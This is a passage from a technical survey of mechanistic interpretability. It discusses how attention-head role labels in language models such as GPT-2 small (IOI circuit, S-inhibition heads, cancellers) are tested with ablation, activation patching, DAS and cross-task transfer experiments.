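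3. **Testing the roles.** Wang kept the groups fixed and set their outputs to zero on 500 new prompts per setting.

The second step gave 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments. These are not 81 different heads, because a head can count once for each family of rules. On the new prompts, the two groups had the predicted effects in all six settings:

| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
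|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

The middle three columns give the change in the logit difference. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Before the removal, the models were not much better than a coin toss, so the heads were interfering with a task that the models could barely do. The accuracy gains depend on the type of ablation. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points, although the logit difference still rose in every setting.

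In the first row, the effects of the two groups cancel out. An analyst who ablated all 14 heads together would see no change in the logit difference and might conclude that none of them matters. The cancellation is less exact with average outputs, where removing both groups lowers the logit difference by 0.17, still only about half the effect of removing the writers alone.

Ranking heads by the size of their effect and ignoring its sign misleads in a different way, because it found mostly harmful heads for the hierarchical rules and mostly helpful ones for the modular rules. On the hierarchical rules, the 20 heads with the largest effects included 9 of the 14 canceller assignments and only 1 of the 27 writer assignments (totals across the three models). On the modular rules, the top 20 included 1 of the 13 canceller assignments and 16 of the 27 writer assignments.

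Wang's figures suggest that the cancellers are not copy suppressors, despite their resemblance to head 10.7. If they worked by suppressing what the writers predict, removing them should make little difference once the writers are gone. But in the 1B model on modular rules, removing the cancellers adds 0.21 to the logit difference whether or not the writers are in place (without the writers, it rises from −0.99 to −0.78). The other settings show a similar pattern. The cancellers could still be reacting to heads outside the writer group. Their mechanism is mostly unknown, and "canceller" describes only the direction of their effect.

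### The same group on another task

The labels still held when Wang moved the groups from one family of rules to the other. In all six transfers, removing writers lowered the logit difference and removing cancellers raised it.

Wang then tested the groups from the 410M model on antonyms and capital cities. The cancellers from the hierarchical rules still worked against the right answer on capitals. On antonyms, removing them lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so the group strongly supports the right answer on that task. This effect is more than five times as large as the effect that led to the heads' label, but the two are not strictly comparable, because the antonym test measured only the right answer's logit, which could fall along with the logits of wrong answers. Wang acknowledges that the task and the measure changed together.

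A group's label can also hide differences between its members. The three cancellers from the modular rules, heads 11.4, 12.0 and 14.3, are also among the six from the hierarchical rules. Removing these three hardly affected antonyms (+0.03). The large effect of removing all six must therefore come from the other three heads, 10.8, 13.1 and 19.15, or from removing them together with the first three. When Wang removed head 11.4 alone, antonyms fell by 0.07, so this head supports them slightly. It has almost no effect on capitals.

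### What a role label has to state

A label needs to include the sign of the effect and what the sign refers to. "Negative" in "negative name mover" refers to the word the head attends to, and that sign is the same on every prompt in the table above. "Canceller" refers to the right answer, so its sign can change with the task. Even on a single task, the sign can depend on the measure. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their averages on the modular rules, the logit difference fell in all three models while accuracy rose.

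A label also needs to name the task and the range of inputs researchers have tested it on. For the six hierarchical cancellers, an accurate label would be "lower the right label relative to the wrong one on four-example number rules in Pythia-410M", which doesn't imply anything about antonyms. Head 10.7 has been tested on a much wider range, so its label would be "lowers the score of words that are already in the text and that earlier layers predict, on ordinary web text in GPT-2 small".

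The label for head 10.7 can be broad because it describes a mechanism. Researchers can use it to predict that the head will harm the right answer in an IOI sentence and help the true answer after a false statement. "Canceller" describes only the direction of an effect, so researchers have to measure that direction again for each new task.

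## What the S-inhibition heads write

Researchers broadly agree that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 of GPT-2 small make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. What information these heads write has been harder to establish. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they could write the identity of the repeated name, making the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. Or they could write its position, making the name movers attend less to the second of the two names, whatever that name is. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal.

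Ablation can't separate the two signals, because removing the heads removes both. Ordinary IOI sentences don't separate them either. John is both the repeated name and the second name, so both signals steer the name movers away from "John". Researchers need prompts in which the two signals point to different names.

### Keeping one signal and inverting the other

Wang and colleagues ran an interchange test, patching the output of all four S-inhibition heads from a second sentence into the original one. They chose the second sentence so that each signal either matched the original or differed from it in a known way. The table shows the six combinations, with invented examples. The logit difference always refers to the original sentence, so a negative value means that the model gives "John" the higher logit.

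| Sentence that supplies the heads' output | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went …, John gave …" (the original) | Kept | Kept | 3.55 |
| "When Alice and Bob went …, Bob gave …" | Random | Kept | 2.45 |
| "When John and Mary went …, Mary gave …" | Inverted | Kept | 1.77 |
| "When John and Mary went …, John gave …" | Kept | Inverted | −0.99 |
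| "When Bob and Alice went …, Bob gave …" | Random | Inverted | −1.96 |
| "When Mary and John went …, Mary gave …" | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because the two signals conflict there, and in both rows the model follows the position signal. In the fourth row, the heads' output comes from a sentence in which John is repeated but is the first name. The token signal should turn the name movers away from "John", while the position signal should turn them away from the first name, which in the original sentence is Mary. The model prefers "John" by 0.99. In the third row the conflict is reversed, and the model prefers "Mary" by 1.77.

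The token signal still matters. With the position signal intact, replacing the names with random ones lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, so about 69% of it remains without any useful information about the name. There is no matching row for a random position, since a repeated name is always either first or second. Inverting both signals gives a logit difference close to the baseline in size but opposite in sign. The name movers then attend to "John" and copy it, as expected if the S-inhibition heads work by directing the name movers' attention.

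Wang and colleagues summarise the table with a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 if the position signal is kept and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1, 0 or −1 for a token signal that is kept, random or inverted. For the fourth row, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, compared with the measured −0.99. The reported mean error is 7% of the baseline. The formula is too low in all six rows, by 0.28 on average, so adding a constant would improve it. The two effects are roughly additive, since inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by similar amounts (4.54, 4.41 or 4.93) whatever the token signal. Inverting the token signal lowers it by 1.78 or 2.17, less than half as much.

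The same method shows where the position signal comes from. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads, which act on the S-inhibition heads, using sentences with an altered position signal. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The earlier heads therefore supply the position and very little of the name's identity. The S-inhibition heads may get the identity more directly, since they attend to the second "John".

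### What "position" means

"Position" is still a vague label. It could mean the word's place counted from the start of the text, its distance from the subject's second mention, or its order among the names. Wang and colleagues patched from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the subject's two mentions. The logit difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after), which rules out the place counted from the start. They expected the signal to mostly encode the distance between the two mentions, but left the question open.

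Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning. The researchers rewrote the output of attention layer 5, which contains an induction head from the circuit, and set one feature at a time to zero. Zeroing three of the features had a notable effect on the logit difference, and all three were active on repeated words that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

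This suggested that the position signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on. Every template in Wang and colleagues' data joins the two names with "and", so the first name was always the one before "and". The new label would also fit the circuit, because induction heads attend to the word after the first mention of the subject, and that word is "and" only if the subject comes first.

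Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without using the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other sentences. They then measured how much of the logit difference remained, where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero.

- In one test, the other sentences had random names, extra text at the start, and extra text between the two mentions of the subject. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference.
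- In the other test, the only change was from "and" to "alongside". The model kept 43%.

The first test didn't do serious damage, as it should have if the signal were the distance between the mentions. Swapping "and" for "alongside" did do damage, which rules out a signal based purely on the order of the names. The "and" label is consistent with both results, but the remaining 43% needs an explanation. The model may treat "alongside" partly like "and", since it also joins two names, or these layers may carry other useful information that the swap doesn't affect.

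The experiment also took place in the layers that supply the S-inhibition heads, rather than in the heads themselves. The heads plausibly pass the signal on unchanged, but they could convert it into another form, such as "avoid the first name". The best-supported label for their output is therefore "mostly which of the two names is the repeated one, and partly what that name is", with "and" as the cue that earlier layers use to work out the position.

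### A benchmark for named variables

MIB's circuit localisation track ignores labels, but its second track, which Mueller and colleagues call causal variable localisation, scores methods with interchange tests. It starts from a causal model, a small program that specifies how the network is supposed to solve the task, with a named variable for each intermediate result. A method must identify which part of the network's activations holds each variable. The benchmark then changes the variable in the program, exchanges the corresponding activations in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree.

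For example, a program for addition might have a variable for carrying the one. When the program adds 17 and 25, the carry is 1 because 7 + 5 is more than 9. If the benchmark sets the carry to 0, its value in 30 + 47, the program outputs 32 instead of 42. If a method has found the activations that hold the carry, replacing them with their values on "30+47=" should make the network output 32 as well. For most tasks the score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these replacements after which the network's output matches the program's.

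A wrong label can pass a test if the prompts are too similar. Mueller and colleagues seemed to find the carry variable in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 when they used pairs of sums that differed only in the carry. But in those pairs the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer. The test failed completely with randomly chosen pairs, where this link disappears, so the activations probably held the tens digit. The label "position" in the IOI task has the same problem. If every sentence joins the names with "and", a method gets the same score whether its variable is called "first or second name" or "before or after 'and'".

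For IOI, the causal model has one variable for the subject's identity and one for its position. Mueller and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment on their own sentences, without the random names, and obtained a similar formula:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 · P + 0.768 · T

This gives a predicted logit difference for each exchange: 2.82 with both signals kept, 1.29 with only the token signal inverted, −1.19 with only the position signal inverted, and −2.73 with both inverted. The score is the mean squared error between the predicted and actual values, so lower is better, and a patch scores worse if it changes the output too much or too little.

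Mueller and colleagues compared four ways of locating the variables in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. The simplest assigns whole heads to each variable. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which individual dimensions of the heads' outputs to exchange. A variant of DBM first converts the outputs into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can use any directions, and trains them so that the patched network matches the causal model.

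| Method | Error for position | Error for identity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| DBM | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DBM on principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS has the lowest error for both variables. Its advantage over whole heads is larger for identity (26%) than for position (10%), which suggests that individual heads mix the two signals. The errors are still large. An error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4, and inverting the token signal should change the logit difference by only about 1.5. Some error is unavoidable because the formula predicts the same value for every sentence, while the network's logit difference varies between sentences. But the benchmark doesn't give the best achievable error, so it is hard to say how good 2.08 is.

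The best division of whole heads assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity to head 8.10. This is weak evidence that 8.10 specialises in identity, because swapping the roles of 7.9 and 8.10 hardly changes the errors. The position error rises from 2.45 to 2.52, and the identity error falls from 2.82 to 2.80. Calling 8.10 "the identity head" on the basis of the best score would therefore be overconfident.

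Nobody submitted an IOI entry to this track in the 2025 competition. Arad and colleagues report that the only team that took part improved on DAS in other tasks by adding non-linear functions to it. They warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the network doesn't have, and they call for more controls.

### Patches that open a new route

Even a single direction may be flexible enough to mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

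To patch a direction v, a researcher changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

patched activation = a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

where a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ is the activation on the other prompt, and v has length 1. This changes the output in the intended way if v satisfies two conditions: the two prompts must differ along v, and moving along v must affect the output. The trouble is that v can get these properties from two unrelated directions. One differs between the prompts but has no effect on anything later (a disconnected direction). The other could affect the output but is the same on both prompts (a dormant direction). Neither does anything when patched alone. When v is the sum of the two, the difference along the disconnected direction pushes the activation along the dormant one.

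Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, ignoring the first. In normal use, only the third value carries the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the sum of the first two directions gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the first two values store the input, although the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0 in normal use.

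Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the IOI task. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position signal in this MLP's hidden activations, and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference, as a percentage. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

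| Patched at the last position | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

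The learned MLP direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly helps the model. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminates most of the effect, even though that part can't influence the output by itself. MLP layers can have many disconnected directions. This one maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 output values, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on the output.

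Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names, objects, places and templates. When they replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so successfully patching a learned direction is weak evidence that a layer carries the signal.

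The evidence for the residual-stream direction is much stronger. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and it keeps most of its effect when restricted to the part that the name movers' queries can read. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). These results support the position label for the S-inhibition heads and don't depend only on the final answer.

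Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching directions in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no signal at that position can bypass the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and adds that its method is less prone to the problem because it looks for independent subspaces instead of maximising the effect of a patch.

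### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. They see such findings as facts about how the network represents information, and think a method should be able to discover them.

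Wu and colleagues support this with the copying network. Makelov and colleagues consider the third hidden value genuine, but it also has a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues remove that part and calculate that the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the genuine direction too. However, they leave the remaining vector shorter than 1, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. With the vector rescaled, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because its rescaled vector is the same. The counterexample is therefore weaker than it looks, but removing the disconnected part doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, since rotating the hidden values can exchange the directions'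 roles.

The reply objects to how the IOI evidence was measured. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing anything important. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair but hardly applies here, because the logit difference started at about 3.5. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

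Wu and colleagues' own results illustrate the weakness of counting flipped answers. When they trained DAS on the position signal in layer 8, accuracy was about 11% at the layer's input, 48% at the attention output and 69% at the layer's output. This agrees with the view that attention in layer 8 adds much of the signal. But each head in the layer scored 0% on its own, including 8.6 and 8.10. Those two together scored less than 20%, although leaving either out of the full set caused the largest drops. They conclude that the signal is spread across many heads. That may be right, but a head that supplies a useful share of the signal would also score 0% if its share were too small to flip an answer.

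Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of another experiment. Makelov and colleagues had found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, for example one that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only has to produce one known answer, and would probably not work for other facts. This objection doesn't affect the IOI result, which used separate test sentences.

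### Where the dispute stands

The two groups disagree more about what to call the result than about how GPT-2 small works. Both find the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the MLP layer normally supplies it. How often misleading directions occur in practice is still disputed, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). That paper also summarises later work, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), which found that patching, DAS and sparse autoencoders commonly produce activations unlike those of the normal model, and analysed when this is harmless.

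Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general explanation and note that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant pathway account. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. The usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so DAS tends to select such parts. In a small Qwen model, one direction that DAS found moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested DAS just before the output across fourteen models, changing only the objective so that it targeted the effect of the whole activation instead of the largest possible effect. This brought DAS close to that target.

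This gives a simple check on Makelov and colleagues' figures. The MLP direction reduces the logit difference by 46.7%, while the whole layer increases it by 8%, so the rest of the layer must offset the direction's effect by roughly 55 percentage points. The residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, but only by 17 points over the whole stream's 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues had noted that their dormant pathway could equally be described as two parts of a layer that cancel out. They thought it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs as part of a real mechanism, and the result with random weights supports their view.

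Patching the whole component is therefore a useful control for any label based on a learned direction. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has almost none, the direction shows what the component could be made to do, and the label needs separate evidence that the component does this in normal use. MIB reports results for whole heads as a baseline, and its IOI score penalises excessive effects, which reduces the incentive to find directions with inflated effects. The score doesn't rule out a direction that produces the predicted logit difference through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

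## Role claims tested on new prompts and new tasks

Researchers usually base a role label on one set of prompts, but the label also implies how the component should behave on other prompts. If a head "carries the addition operation", putting its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran such tests on attention heads in Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, number comparisons, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times.

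### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often run together:

| Evidence | Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the head | The behaviour depends on the head |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to read the task from the head's output | The information is there, whether or not the model uses it |
| Ablation reversal | Remove the head, then restore its own output from the same prompt | The model needs the head at the restored positions |
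| Cross-prompt transfer | Move the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation | The output carries the computation, if matched controls have less effect |

A head can pass the first three tests under a wrong label. For example, "arithmetic head" would be the wrong label for head 23.12 in Qwen, although the head matters for arithmetic and looked specific to it in the first ablation tests. Restoring its output at the answer positions repaired all of the damage, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired only 2%. But when Quirke let Qwen generate answers to a larger set of questions, ablating the head made the model lose 9.2% of the arithmetic answers and 10% of the answers on another task, mostly clock times.

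Decodability is particularly weak evidence. Quirke found that random heads from the same layers were at least as good as the selected heads for telling the tasks apart.

### A head for clock arithmetic

The best candidate for a head that carries an operation was head 0.0 in Qwen, on questions about clock times. It leads a set of five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. The task was readable from its output. Quirke then ablated the head and restored its output at some positions only, measuring

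recovery = (damage from ablation − damage left after restoring) / damage from ablation

Recovery was 0.82 for the prompt positions and 0.06 for the answer positions. The model therefore depends on this head while it processes the question, when it has to determine whether to add or subtract.

Two prompts, invented here to fit Quirke's template, illustrate the transfer test. The target prompt is "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" and the source prompt is "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" If head 0.0 carries the operation, copying its output from the source to the target should shift the model's answer from 2:00 towards 8:00. In Quirke's experiment, the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as probable. Without a control, this would look like a successful transfer of addition.

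The control used a source prompt that asked for the same operation as the target but differed in other ways. This patch brings in no new operation, so it should have little effect if the head carries only the operation. But the source answer rose by 1.338, or 3.8 times. Something other than the operation must have caused that rise, and could also account for all of the 1.209. Quirke also found that impossible answers and answers in the wrong format became more probable along with the source answer.

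The head therefore seems to pass on broad information about the prompt, which is unsurprising because a first-layer head reads the tokens before any other layer has processed them. The operation could still be a small part of that information, but the label "carries the operation" is justified only if the effect is larger than the control's, and it was 0.129 smaller. Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so the negative sign of the difference means little.

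### What a failed transfer leaves open

Quirke ran the transfer test with its full set of controls in about 8 of the 15 pairings of model and task, and found no clean transfer in any of them. To count, a transfer had to beat the controls and change which answer the model ranked first. The heads below all matter mainly while the model reads the prompt:

| Model and task | Head | Best recovery from prompt positions | Change in source answer |
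|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (control similar) |

Restoring a head's own output can thus repair nearly all of the damage even when moving that output to another prompt has no effect. In the token and position test on the S-inhibition heads, however, moving outputs between prompts did change the model's preference in the way the labels predicted.

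A transfer test can fail because it is too insensitive to detect a real signal, so Quirke tried it on signals known to be there. One was a function vector in Qwen, an average activation that represents a task. Adding it to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The head transfers also had to override an explicit request, so the success with unspecified prompts doesn't show that the test could have detected an effect from the heads.

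The other check used a two-layer transformer that Quirke trained from three random seeds to add and subtract modulo 10 (keeping only the last digit). With one seed, a compact signal for the operation formed in the residual stream. Adding the signal for the other operation raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest control. No strong signal formed with the other two seeds, so those runs can't be used to judge the test's sensitivity. This check shows that the method can detect an override in the residual stream of a toy model, but not that it can detect one in an attention head.

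Quirke also looked for a transferable operation in Qwen's residual stream, using problems such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A classifier could easily tell the two operations apart. Adding the direction that separated them produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. In one of the two sets of trials, adding the direction hardly affected the model, so that null result is weaker.

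Quirke concludes that the failed transfers don't prove that the roles are absent. The computation may be in MLP layers or spread over several heads. The tests also covered only 25 questions per task, in fixed templates. When a researcher changes one head, the rest of the network still processes the word "before" in the prompt.

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B three facts about which points in a graph are connected and asked whether fact 1, or in other prompts fact 2, was true. Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, from the fact number in the question onwards, made both models answer about the other fact. This worked on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers, while random edits changed none of the answers. A signal can therefore override an explicit request in a large model,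 at least when the researcher edits the whole residual stream at several positions.

In Gemma, they followed a late head they call H3. When the question named fact 1 but the edit pointed to fact 2, fact 2's share of H3's response rose by 97.1 percentage points. But restoring H3's original output, with the edit still in place, undid only 1.6% of the change in the answer. H3's response depends almost entirely on which fact the model is reading, but a transfer test on H3 alone would probably have looked like a failure.

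The same result shows how a label can be too narrow. "Responds to fact 1" describes H3 correctly under only one of the two instructions, while "responds to the fact the model is reading" describes it correctly under both.

### The IOI roles when both names repeat

Wang and colleagues tested their account of the IOI circuit on new prompts. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, so that Mary and John each appeared twice. The share of prompts on which the model assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

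The prediction was right about the direction, but the three-step algorithm implies a larger effect. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have no name left to output and should do no better than chance. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean logit difference of 2.12 on similar prompts, which still makes the right name about eight times as probable as the wrong one.

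Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit again on these prompts and found the same 26 heads, with ten extra edges for the second "Mary". Component precision and recall would both be 1, even though the published algorithm doesn't explain the behaviour. The S-inhibition heads act against either repeated name, so they renamed them inhibition heads. The original label included "S" because only the subject was repeated in the original prompts.

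The evidence only partly explains how the model still favours the right name. In the intact model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", while heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John". This pattern helps explain the right answers, but not why these two heads attend more to "John". The model also does better when Mary is the first name in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues link this to head 2.2, a previous-token head that favours whichever name came first.

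Running the published circuit alone would have hidden the problem. On these prompts, its logit difference was 2.72, higher than the full model's 2.12. With three mentions of Mary, the circuit scored 3.17 and the full model 1.23. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which cuts the paths into the duplicate-token heads from every name except the second "John". The circuit can then detect only that John is repeated, so the ablation itself helps identify Mary as the answer. Restoring the paths from the repeated mentions of Mary reduced the circuit's logit differences to 1.62 and 0.97, respectively. New prompts therefore test a label properly only if the researcher also runs the intact model.

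### From names to colours

Merullo and colleagues tested the IOI labels on a different task. They gave GPT-2 Medium one solved example followed by a question such as "On the table, there is a blue pencil, a black necklace ..." The model always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

Merullo and colleagues found 32 important heads across the colour task and IOI, 25 of them important in both. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated word "pencil", and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The circuits differ mainly between these two steps. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads' attention away from certain tokens, while in the colour task three "content gatherer" heads pass them information about which object the question is about. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers'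 attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, roughly chance.

An overlap of 78% is weaker evidence of shared roles than it may seem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and found that even unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, shared many components. Ablating another task's circuit damaged a task nearly as much as ablating its own, with an average gap of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on the method used to find the circuits. This criticism applies only partly to the colour task, because much of the overlap in that study came from MLP layers, and Merullo and colleagues counted attention heads. They also found that IOI and the Greater-Than task shared only 3 of the 18 components.

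Even a shared head can produce different outputs on different tasks. According to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), head 16.25 in Llama 3.1 8B promotes city-related words when the task is to name capitals and company-related words when it is to name a product's maker.

Besides measuring overlap, Merullo and colleagues used the labels to make a prediction. On the colour task, the inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. They slightly hurt performance, since replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. As with the cancellers, whether they helped or hurt depended on the task. But if the IOI label describes their mechanism, making them attend to the wrong colours should reduce the mover heads' attention to those colours.

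To test this, the researchers forced the three inhibition heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. They did the same to the negative mover head, 19.1, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The combined intervention caused no new mistakes. The researchers used the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so the gain doesn't mean that GPT-2 Medium could reach 93.7% unaided.

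Higher accuracy alone does not confirm the inhibition label either, because any head that directly lowered the score of the wrong colours would also raise accuracy, as the negative mover did. The mover heads provide more specific evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition label predicts these changes, while a label such as "lowers the score of the wrong answer" does not.

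The intervention supports a claim only about what the inhibition heads do when they attend to the right place. In normal use, they slightly hurt GPT-2 Medium's performance on colours.

### Why a new task is a harder test

Researchers choose a label because it fits their results on the original task, so a good fit there is partly guaranteed. Other labels may fit just as well. Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change the odds between a label and a rival:

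new odds = old odds × P(result | label) / P(result | rival)

Suppose the rival label for the inhibition heads is "make the mover heads avoid repeated names, and do nothing else". On IOI sentences, both labels predict that the mover heads will avoid the repeated name. If that result has a probability of 0.9 under each label, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. On the colour task, the labels make different predictions about what happens when the heads attend to colours. If the observed shift in attention has a probability of 0.8 under the original label and 0.1 under the rival, the odds in favour of the original label rise eightfold. These numbers are invented, but the ratio can be large only where the labels' predictions differ, and a new task is a good place to find such differences.

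Quirke's failed transfers are hard to interpret because nobody knows how often the test misses an operation that a single head in these models does carry. If the head doesn't carry the operation, a clean transfer will almost certainly fail. By the same formula, a failure therefore multiplies the odds of the label by about the test's miss rate, which is only 0.8 if the test misses 80% of the time but 0.1 if it misses 10%.

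The colour task was also a favourable choice. Merullo and colleagues picked it because it seemed to call for the same strategy as IOI. The overlap shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the important IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved as movers on the colour task.

*Talking Heads*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, tested the label on a third task, this time in GPT-2 small. The prompt lists some objects, then lists all but one of them again in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects without intervention, as their label predicts. The colour task couldn't provide this evidence about the intact model. The researchers then set the heads' signal according to the position of the right answer, which raised accuracy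 from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four.

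## The same weights read as different algorithms

Researchers can agree on a network's components and still disagree about its algorithm. Two teams studied the same kind of small network, trained to combine permutations, and reported different algorithms, even though they could inspect every neuron and the mathematics of the task was fully known.

### Combining shuffles

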